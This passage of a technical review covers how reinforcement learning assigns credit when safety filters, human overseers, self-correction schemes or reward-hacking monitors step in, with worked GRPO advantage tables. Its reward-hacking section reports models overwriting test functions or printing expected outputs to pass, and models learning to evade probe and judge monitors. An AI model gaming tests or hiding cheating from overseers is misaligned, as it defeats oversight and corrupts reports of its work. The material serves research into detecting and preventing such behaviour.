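If the proposal gets the credit, training makes the agent more likely to propose driving on. That proposal gets 2.5 times as large a push as stopping does, because the agent already proposes it 2.5 times as often. The expected reward depends only on the total probability of the two proposals that end in stopping, so training raises that total and reinforces whichever proposal is already more common. The agent does well while the filter is on, but drives through red lights if someone removes it.

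If the executed action gets the credit, the agent updates as though it had proposed stopping. This is imitation of the filter, and driving on becomes less likely because stopping becomes more likely. The agent did not sample the executed action from its own policy, so the choice of baseline now affects the average update. For example, subtracting the average reward of 0.7 changes the average update for driving on from −0.35 to zero. An agent that has learned to copy the filter might not need it, but this isn't guaranteed.

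A penalty for being corrected restores the contrast between driving on and stopping. A penalty of 0.5 is too small to discourage driving on at first, because the corrected proposal still earns 0.5, more than the average of 0.45. As stopping becomes more common, the average rises above 0.5 and training begins to make driving on less likely. A penalty above 0.6 discourages it from the start. If the penalty works, the agent learns to propose safe actions by itself and may no longer need the filter.

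Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the size of the penalty for being corrected can be irrelevant. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, but five succeed only because a filter corrected their mistakes. Without a penalty, all eight get the same reward. With a penalty of any size, the five corrected rollouts get an advantage of −0.775 and the other three get +1.291.

### Shields and human overseers

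In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built a filter, called a shield, from formal safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. In one example, the agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres flow in per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since the tank might overflow before the valve could close again.

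One version of the shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on shielding software, trains agents this way with MaskablePPO, a form of PPO designed for restricted action choices. Removing unsafe actions avoids aliasing because the agent can't propose them, but it also prevents the agent from learning that they are unsafe, so the agent still needs the shield after training.

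In the other version, the agent chooses an action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues gave the executed action its normal reward and considered two rules for the rejected proposal: a negative reward, or the same reward as the executed action. They concluded that the shield has to stay on under both rules. If the rewards are the same, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals. A negative reward teaches the agent that the proposal is unsafe, but the agent may still propose unsafe actions at the end of training.

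Their experiments don't make a strong case for penalties. In one, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The agent that trained without penalties and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions to choose from found the best route, while agents that trained with penalties or proposed one action at a time found worse ones. But these results measure performance with the shield on, and the main benefit of a penalty would be safer proposals once the shield is off.

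In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the penalty part of their method. A person watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and replaced the reward with a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it.

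The penalties made attempted catastrophes rare but didn't end them. In Pong, where moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe, the trained agent still attempted one about every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when Saunders and colleagues turned off learning and had the agent always take its most likely action, but they continued if the agent was still learning. The researchers attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

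The agent can learn from a penalty only when it proposes an action that is penalised. Once it has learned to avoid that action, the penalties stop, and further training on the rest of the game can make it forget what it learned. Other agents in the same study received large penalties without any blocking, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues therefore kept the Blocker on permanently. These were small networks learning from scratch, so a large pretrained model might forget less.

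### Agents trained with and without a correction penalty

The filter in Markgraf and colleagues' study works on continuous actions, such as the force from a motor, and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the motor can apply a force of up to 8 but only forces up to 3 are safe. The filter changes proposals of 4, 6 and 8 to 3. Many agents learn with a critic, a second network that estimates the return of each action, and adjust their actions in the direction that raises its estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for every proposal above 3, so an agent that proposes 8 gets no signal to propose less. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

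Their penalty is a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the example, this is w(u − 3)² for a proposal u, and the agent can use its slope to move proposals back towards 3. They tested the penalty on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, managing a building's battery and heat pump, and navigating around obstacles. The table gives results for A2C, which uses a critic and samples actions from a learned distribution. Returns closer to zero are better.

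| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, w = 0.1 | Interventions, w = 1 | Return, no penalty | Return, w = 0.1 | Return, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 170.0 | 1.0 | 50.8 | −177.1 | −32.9 | −114.2 |
| Quadrotor | 199.9 | 161.6 | 64.0 | −66.1 | −50.5 | −50.3 |
| Energy | 17.5 | 12.6 | 4.7 | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.7 |
| Navigation | 56.9 | 66.4 | 100.0 | −19.5 | −22.0 | −50.2 |

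On the first three tasks, the penalty reduced interventions without lowering the return. On the pendulum it almost eliminated them, but only at the lower weights. In the navigation task, interventions rose and returns fell. The best route there passes close to obstacles, so the agent has to balance speed against safety, and the agent without a penalty was already doing well. The penalty also depends on squared distance, so even many tiny corrections add very little to it. This might explain how interventions could rise, but the experiments don't test this.

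Results with TD3, an algorithm whose policy picks a single action in each state, were also mixed. On the quadrotor, a penalty weight of 2 cut interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return from −49.4 to −42.8. On the energy task, a weight of 1 cut interventions from 17 to zero but worsened the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, the agent needed almost no interventions even without a penalty, because learning to balance the pendulum also taught it to stay in the safe region. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an inaccurate critic can help, because its errors may leave a slope where an accurate critic would be flat.

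Aliasing can also stop an agent from learning the task at all. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on safety filters, reports runs in which the filter mapped much of the action range to the same executed action early in training. The critic then learned a value that didn't depend on the action, so the policy received no gradient.

Some recent work gives the credit to the executed action instead. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains agents to imitate the safe actions that the filter executed, with extra weight on the moments when it intervened. This is meant to let the agents run without the filter later. But as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out, an agent's dependence on a filter does no harm if the filter is always there.

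*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two robotics systems in which a person can take over from the robot. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when the person steps in, while HIL-SERL stores the person's corrective actions as training data. The penalty works even if the person's actions are far from ideal, because the person only has to recognise a mistake, whereas imitation also requires them to know how to correct it.

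### Language models that revise their own answers

A language model can correct its own first attempt. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini models answer a question, then told them that the answer might contain an error and asked them to correct it if so. The instruction was the same whether or not the first answer was right. If only the second answer is scored, a wrong first answer that the model then fixes scores as high as one that was right from the start.

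When Kumar and colleagues scored only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. The safety-filter experiments might suggest a different result, with the model continuing to make bad first attempts and fix them. But the model could earn full reward either by learning to correct mistakes or by giving its best answer first and repeating it, and the reward did not favour either strategy. The same parameters write both answers, so training the model to do better on the second can also improve the first.

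Fine-tuning on examples of corrections didn't solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues used a method called STaR to collect cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer, and trained the model on them. The first answer was wrong in all these examples, so none showed the model keeping a right answer. After training, it changed right answers to wrong ones on 19.6% of problems, up from 15.8%. Adding examples in which both answers were right reduced this to 2.2%, but the model also fixed wrong answers on fewer problems, 2.6% instead of 5.4%.

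### Scoring each attempt separately

The usual way to assign credit over several steps is to give each action all the reward that comes after it, which Shen and colleagues call reward-to-go. An action then gets no credit for earlier rewards, but a wrong first answer still gets credit for a later correction. SCoRe, a two-stage method from Kumar and colleagues, gives each answer only its own reward.

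In the first stage, SCoRe rewards only the second answer and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first answers close to those of the original model. The first answers therefore still contain mistakes, and the model can't raise its reward just by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The first answer gets r₁, and the second gets

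r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α set to 10. KL penalties aside, the four possible outcomes earn the following rewards.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward if only the second counts | SCoRe, first answer | SCoRe, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without separate rewards, the bonus could teach the model to fail on purpose. Suppose the first answer also received γ times the second answer's reward. The first answer would then receive γ(1 + α) if it was wrong and the second was right, and 1 + γ if both were right. Making a mistake and fixing it would earn a higher reward whenever γα is more than 1, which with α at 10 means any γ above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which puts γα just below 1, and the model still learned not to correct itself.

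On average, the bonus only gives more weight to the second answer's reward, although it appears to reward fixing a mistake far more than leaving a right answer alone. Once the model has given its first answer, r₁ is fixed, so subtracting αr₁ acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected update. This leaves (1 + α)r₂. With α at 10, the second answer's reward therefore counts eleven times as much, relative to both the first answer's reward and the KL penalty, as it would without the bonus.

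The table gives Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions. Pair-SFT fine-tunes the model on wrong answers that the researchers paired with right ones. The figures are percentages of all 500 problems.

| Method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
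| STaR, with examples of right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, asking the model to check its work made its answers worse. SCoRe reversed this, mostly by teaching the model to leave right answers alone. The trained model also corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from 9.5%. The gain from the first answer to the second was 4.4 points with the full method, but only 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage.

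Some of the improvement doesn't come from revision. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model to give only one answer, it got 61.8% right. SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points better, but each problem took two attempts. Revision helped more on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe got 52.4% right on the first attempt and 64.6% on the second. Its first attempts were slightly worse than before training, when it got 53.7%, so rewarding the first answer separately doesn't guarantee that it will improve.

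Ren and colleagues' method separates the credit differently, by comparing revisions only with one another, so a failed answer gets no credit for a successful revision.

Scoring every attempt also requires a grader that can judge all of them. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write GPU programs over several turns, reports that in early experiments a small model often copied or called the reference program it was supposed to replace. When the model couldn't write a correct program, these attempts were probably the only ones to earn a positive reward, and normalising the advantages reinforced them strongly.

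## Detected cheating dropped from training or penalised

In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn full reward without doing its task. GRPO then reinforces the exploit just as it would an honest solution. An overseer with a monitor for such cheating can drop the flagged rollouts from training, which removes the reward for cheating, or penalise them, which can also train the model not to cheat.

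### A coding task with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two treatments on programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that a solution could replace the real tests by defining its own function of that name.

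Before training, the model overwrote the tests in 0.09% of its answers. In a first round of experiments, reported in December 2025, the model found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it cheated on about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it overwrote the tests even though its solution was right.

Wong and colleagues count an answer as a hack only if it fails the real tests and passes the model's own. This excludes answers that overwrite the tests but either are correct anyway or fail even the model's own tests.

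The standard penalty subtracts 3, the full reward for passing, so a caught hack earns 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that compiles but fails. The filter, called screening in the paper, acts before GRPO computes the advantages. According to an appendix, flagged rollouts don't count towards the group's mean or standard deviation and add nothing to the policy gradient, but the KL penalty still applies to them.

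The order of filtering and computing advantages matters most when the only pass in a group is a hack. In a group of one hack and 15 honest failures, computing the advantages before dropping the hack would leave each failure with an advantage of −0.258 and nothing positive to balance it. The gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over all the model's answers, so pushing down every honest failure moves the model, on average, towards the hack. Filtering first leaves 15 equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group.

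### Hacking under a perfect monitor

In the December experiments, the team first used the true labels as the monitor. Hacking stayed at about 0% with penalties but reached 0.9% with filtering. Under filtering, attempts to overwrite the tests kept growing even though the filter removed every successful hack. Each figure comes from three runs of 200 steps. In the 2026 paper, the team trained for 400 steps and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. Hacking took over in four of the ten runs that used the perfect filter.

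Hacking can spread even when no hack contributes to an update. Wong and colleagues point out that the filter removes only hacks. Correct solutions that also overwrite the tests stay in training and earn full reward, and no penalty teaches the model that overwriting is bad.

The arithmetic suggests that the filter can even reward overwriting. Suppose the model gets 4 of 16 answers right and overwrites the tests in half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. If every overwrite works, the group contains six hacks. The table gives each answer's advantage.

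| Answer | Number | No intervention | Hacks filtered | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, tests untouched | 2 | +0.775 | +1.225 | +1.732 | +1.441 |
| Right, tests overwritten | 2 | +0.775 | +1.225 | +1.732 | +1.441 |
| Wrong, tests overwritten (hack) | 6 | +0.775 | removed | −0.577 | −1.121 |
| Wrong, tests untouched | 6 | −1.291 | −0.816 | −0.577 | +0.160 |
| Total for answers that overwrite | 8 | +6.20 | +2.45 | 0 | −3.84 |

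In the original group, overwriting is equally common among right and wrong answers. The filter removes the hacks, which are the wrong answers that overwrote their tests, so every remaining overwriting answer is right and training favours overwriting. With a penalty of 3, the hacks count as ordinary wrong answers and the net effect on overwriting is zero. With a penalty of 6, training discourages overwriting.

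Failed attempts would weaken this effect, because they stay in the filtered group as wrong answers that overwrite the tests. Wong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits one of the filtered runs that broke down, where failed attempts and correct solutions with overwritten tests came to make up most of the answers left after filtering.

The penalty has these effects only if the trainer applies it before normalising the rewards. Wu and Tang (2026) stress this order for a similar task in *From Rebound to Remedy*. If the trainer instead subtracted the penalty from the normalised advantages, the group's mean would still count the six hacks as successes, and each honest solution would get an advantage of +0.775 instead of +1.732.

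A better label would flag every attempt to cheat, whether or not it worked. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at coding problems and labelled whether each took a shortcut separately from whether the shortcut worked. They measured how often a monitor gave a shortcut a higher suspicion score than an answer without one to the same problem. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits scored the shortcut higher 13% to 65% of the time, so most of them usually rated shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Monitors trained on all attempts, successful or not, scored the shortcut higher 96% to 99.8% of the time.

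### Monitors that make mistakes

The December experiments also tested four imperfect monitors. Two used the true labels with either 10% or 30% flipped at random. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and one was a judge model that read the answers. Across all the monitors, including the perfect one, hacking exceeded 20% in four filtered runs and one penalised run. With three runs per setting, that difference could be chance.

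Filtering damaged the model's coding less than penalties did. At equal monitor accuracy, filtered models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. This is probably because a false alarm under filtering only removes an honest answer from training, while a penalty trains the model away from it.

Filtering failed in one run because the monitor flagged more than half of all rollouts. Removing them left a small batch, so the hacks the monitor had missed strongly influenced training. Hacking then took over within a few steps.

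A penalty can fail because cheating still pays on average. Suppose the monitor is wrong about 10% of answers. A hack then earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 3.5 the rest of the time, or 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues compare this with about 1.25 for an honest attempt when the model solves 35% of problems. More generally, let p be the share of problems the model solves and e the monitor's error rate. With a penalty of 3,

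average reward of a hack = 0.5 + 3e

average reward of an honest attempt = 0.5 + 3p − 3e

so hacking pays whenever p is less than 2e. The break-even point is a solve rate of 20% for a monitor with 10% errors and 60% for one with 30% errors. A monitor that is wrong half the time gives no protection at all. The model started out solving about 20% of the training problems, right at the break-even point for the better of these monitors. One of the three December runs with that monitor and a penalty did end in hacking.

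GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant solve rate is per problem. On a problem the model never solves, hacking earns more reward than honest attempts if the monitor misses even an occasional hack.

As expected, hacking was less common on easier problems. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on a set where the model's initial solve rate was 49%. Honest successes raise the group's mean reward, which shrinks the advantage a hack receives. In a group of 16, a hack gets an advantage of +2.65 alongside one honest solution, but +0.88 alongside eight. Wu and Tang tested this more directly by limiting how many correct rollouts could count towards each update. Both of their models began hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

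### How large a penalty must be

A penalty can also be too small even when the monitor works. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition programming problems, with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if not, ψ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model couldn't edit the tests, but it could cheat by printing the expected outputs. The system prompt said that this counted as success, because the model rarely cheated without such a prompt.

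A cheat that passes earns 1 − λ if the monitor flags it with full confidence. An honest failure earns 0 if the monitor scores it 0, so the caught cheat ranks higher whenever λ is less than 1. The table gives results on held-out problems for the team's first monitor, which reads the model's activations as it writes. One training set included problems whose visible tests were wrong, so only a cheat could pass them.

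| Training problems | λ | Cheats among passing answers | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some with wrong tests | 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Some with wrong tests | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| Some with wrong tests | 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Some with wrong tests | 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| All with correct tests | 0 | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| All with correct tests | 2 | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| All with correct tests | 10 | 4.7% | 28.7% |

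A penalty of λ = 0.5 had almost no effect, probably in part because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. In a group with two caught cheats and six honest failures, each cheat gets an advantage of +1.732 whether its reward is 1, 0.5 or 0.01. Once λ is above 1, each cheat gets −1.732. When λ is exactly 1, a cheat with a monitor score of 0.9 still gets a reward of 0.1, which GRPO also scales up to +1.732.

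This can't be the whole explanation. A second monitor, which ran the model again on a question about whether it had been truthful, reduced cheating to 52.5% at λ = 0.5. When training continued at λ = 1, cheating fell to zero under the first monitor but stayed at about half of all passes under the second.

Smaller penalties can work if the model often succeeds honestly, because caught cheats then score lower than the honest successes they are compared with. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can cheat by changing the test or the problem. In the main experiment, a cheat earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. Although this was always more than the 0 for an honest failure, all three penalties kept cheating below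 20%, and the larger ones worked better.

The difference probably comes from how often honest attempts succeed. Cheating earns more on average than an honest attempt if the reward for a caught cheat is higher than the honest success rate. In the number game, that rate reached about 78% under the best training conditions, so even a cheat rewarded with 0.75 could earn less than an honest attempt. The honest success rate of Jiang and colleagues' model never got much beyond 30%, so a cheat rewarded with 0.5 still earned more. The monitor in the number game also made no mistakes, because every cheat required changing a file, which a simple file comparison revealed.

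### Clean data and inoculation prompting

Khalifa and colleagues also compared penalties with other remedies. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but it did when it was first fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions were cheats that had passed the tests. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model cheated on 96% of problems.

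Removing those cheats before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model reached its honest success rate of 78%. Filtering requires checking a fixed set of answers only once, whereas a penalty requires a monitor throughout training. But filtering prevents the habit from forming, so this result doesn't show how to correct a model that already cheats.

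Instructions not to tamper with the tests also suppressed cheating, but they damaged the model's honest performance. The honest success rate fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one. Penalties allowed honest performance to recover and keep improving. Outside the game, on HumanEval, the share of passing answers that involved cheating fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

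In inoculation prompting, the trainer tells the model to exploit the loophole during training, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. GRPO still rewards cheating, but the model may learn to cheat only when it sees the instruction. Improvements from training with hints may not carry over to prompts without hints, and inoculation prompting makes use of this weakness.

In the number game, inoculation prompting almost eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, though honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Results varied more in Wong and colleagues' December experiments, where some models rarely cheated without the instruction and others cheated almost all the time. The prompt that best prevented cheating also harmed the model's coding the most.

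### Learning not to cheat or not to be caught

When a monitor misses some hacks, each group contains a second contrast, between caught and missed hacks. Suppose a group has three honest solutions, seven honest failures and six hacks, of which the monitor catches three. The table uses the rewards from Wong and colleagues' coding task.

| Treatment | Honest solutions and missed hacks | Caught hacks | Honest failures | Total for all six hacks | Gap between missed and caught hacks |
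|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.882 | +0.882 | −1.134 | +5.29 | 0 |
| Caught hacks filtered | +1.080 | removed | −0.926 | +3.24 | 1.08 |
| Penalty of 3 | +1.291 | −0.775 | −0.775 | +1.55 | 2.07 |
| Penalty of 6 | +1.119 | −1.635 | −0.258 | −1.55 | 2.75 |

The total reward for hacking falls from the top row to the bottom, but only the largest penalty makes it negative. The gap in reward between missed and caught hacks also grows. If the missed hacks have something in common, the model can learn to produce more of them, so the same penalty can teach it either to stop cheating or to avoid detection.

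The results of the 2026 paper fit this pattern. Wong and colleagues measured the strength of the monitor's signal, meaning how large its penalties were compared with the rest of the reward, during the first 20 steps. They varied it by changing the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor flagged an answer, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. Runs with a stronger signal were less likely to end in hacking (correlation −0.65). In runs with a probe, a stronger signal also went with larger shifts in the model's activations that lowered the probe's score, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.24), so the evidence for this drawback is weaker than the evidence for the benefit.

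Weak penalties failed in a simpler way. The model learned to hack despite them, without first learning to avoid the monitor.

With the standard penalty of 3, most runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was a probe or a judge model. There had been no hacking in three runs penalised with the December probe, but that probe was trained on hacks in the same coding task. The later probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception, and before the model's training began it caught only about half of the hacks. When Wong and colleagues retrained a probe on hacks from three of their unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty, it suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in runs with new seeds. In the runs with new seeds, however, the model's activations shifted away from what the probe could detect.

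The models avoided detection by probes in two stages. They first produced more of the hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning, and their activations shifted only after hacking had become common. Against judge models, they changed how they presented their hacks. This lowered the accuracy of the judge used in training by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%.

Filtering with a probe completely prevented the shift in activations. A flagged rollout has no advantage under filtering, so training never pushes the model away from whatever the probe detected. Some of these runs still ended in hacking, because the hacks the probe had always missed stayed in training and earned full reward. Filtering with judge models had no such benefit.

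Random mistakes are much harder to exploit. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random, so whether a monitor missed a hack did not depend on anything in the answer. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal. Four judge models performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones held up better during it.

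A shift in activations doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned to fool the probe, because training on successful hacks may itself change how a model represents hacking. In a follow-up analysis of the same task, a probe's scores for a fixed set of hacks fell by 0.17 even in a model trained without a probe. The average shift in runs with the standard probe penalty was 0.24, so training on hacks could account for much of that shift.

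That explanation can't account for one run in which the model never hacked. The probe was so sensitive that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them wrongly. By step 400 it flagged almost none, because the model's activations had shifted. When the team then tested the probe on hacks from other models, it caught 48%, down from 89% before the run. The model had learned to avoid the probe purely from false alarms, and nothing in its answers showed this.

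A strong penalty with many false alarms can also make doing nothing the best option. When Wong and colleagues used a penalty that grew with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that were neither correct nor flagged. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar with their truthfulness monitor at λ = 10. Late in training, the penalty subtracted an average of 1.99 from the reward for honest solutions, while passing added only 1. The share of held-out attempts with no code rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. A version of the monitor trained on better labels didn't have this effect.

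Jiang and colleagues are more optimistic about monitors that read activations. When they used a monitor based on word frequencies as a penalty, it soon failed, and cheating returned to 46% of passing answers in training. The activation monitors stayed accurate, even after 360 steps. But each step used only eight rollouts, so the longest runs contained 2,880, compared with 102,400 in each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs. The model therefore had far less opportunity to learn to avoid the monitors. These monitors were also trained on the same kind of task, as were the more successful of Wong and colleagues' probes.

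Wong and colleagues tried to combine these lessons in two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. They used easier questions and filtered with a probe set to flag answers readily. On validation data, the probe caught 75% of the hacks but also flagged 48% of the other answers. The combined approach reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered medical accuracy by only 1.2 points.

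In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. The same approach reduced hacking by only 9 points, because the probe caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training and filtering can't remove hacks it doesn't flag. Penalising the hacks flagged by a more capable judge with a lower threshold eliminated the hacking.

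## Rejection sampling that trains only on successes

Rejection sampling drops every failure from training, whereas a filter that drops detected cheats from GRPO leaves the honest failures in. RAFT, the simplest form of rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, then samples new answers from the updated model and repeats.

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with GRPO and PPO on maths problems, sampling four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round. They also tested RAFT++, which adds GRPO's clipping rule and weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it. The table gives average accuracy on three maths test sets.

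| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO on both. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had dropped sharply. A model with low entropy keeps writing similar answers, so it rarely finds new correct ones to train on. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and improved its later results, so the lack of failed answers in the training data was not the only cause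 of the slowdown.

### Why prompts with no correct answer hurt REINFORCE

Xiong and colleagues then asked why GRPO does better than REINFORCE. Their version of REINFORCE gives each correct answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, with no baseline. Removing prompts whose answers were all wrong improved results more than any other single change, while removing prompts whose answers were all correct did little. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of prompts. Dividing its rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding the all-wrong prompts.

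GRPO gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, although it has no separate step that discards such groups. REINFORCE without a baseline instead lowers the probability of all those answers, and on a prompt the model almost never solves, that update is mostly noise.

One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the mean from REINFORCE's rewards also zeroes the all-wrong groups, but it didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from where it started. The treatment of mixed groups must matter too.

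The finding also can't explain GRPO's lead over RAFT, because RAFT doesn't train on all-wrong groups either, since they contain no correct answers. The two methods differ in whether they train on the failures from mixed groups. Reinforce-Rej keeps these failures and scored 0.3 and 0.9 points higher than RAFT++, so training on failures added less than a point in this experiment.

### What successes and failures each contribute

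Failures should contribute a larger share of the update when the model succeeds more often. As before, let p be the model's success rate on a prompt and D the average score (the gradient of the log-probability) of its successes minus that of its failures. Because the scores average to zero overall, successes have an average score of (1−p)D and failures have one of −pD. GRPO's update is proportional to the successes' average score minus the failures', so successes supply a share 1−p of the expected update and failures supply the remaining p.

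Discarding the failures removes only 2% of the expected update when the model solves a problem 2% of the time, but 90% when it solves the problem 90% of the time.

Both halves push in the same direction on average, but the updates from individual answers don't. Suppose a model solves an equation by factoring with probability 0.6, by the quadratic formula with probability 0.3 and by guessing with probability 0.1, and only guessing gives a wrong answer. The table shows the update to the logit of each approach, with a reward of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

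| Sampled answer | Factoring | Formula | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring (right) | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Formula (right) | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Guess (wrong) | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Average, successes only | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Average, failures only | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

Each success with factoring or the formula makes the other less likely, while each failure makes both more likely. Over many samples the averages are identical, but in any one batch the shifts between the two approaches don't cancel exactly.

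This matters most once every attempt succeeds. Training on failures then stops, because there are none. Training on successes continues to raise the probability of whichever approach the model happened to sample, and over many batches the model can drift towards using only one. The usual objective doesn't correct this drift because, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, it doesn't depend on how probability is divided among correct answers. On a problem that the model never solves, training on successes does nothing, while training on failures changes the model in random directions.

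So training on successes alone should reduce diversity on problems the model has mastered, and training on failures alone should be unreliable on problems it can't solve.

### Training on one half at a time

To measure diversity, researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all problems. They sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

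pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different results at higher k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has a pass@k of 50% at every k. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

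In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, using either only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. Training only on correct answers is close to RAFT++. The researchers then sampled 256 answers to each test problem. Their own method, Weighted REINFORCE, uses both kinds of answer but gives successes a tenth of the weight it gives failures.

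| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 16 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 16 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
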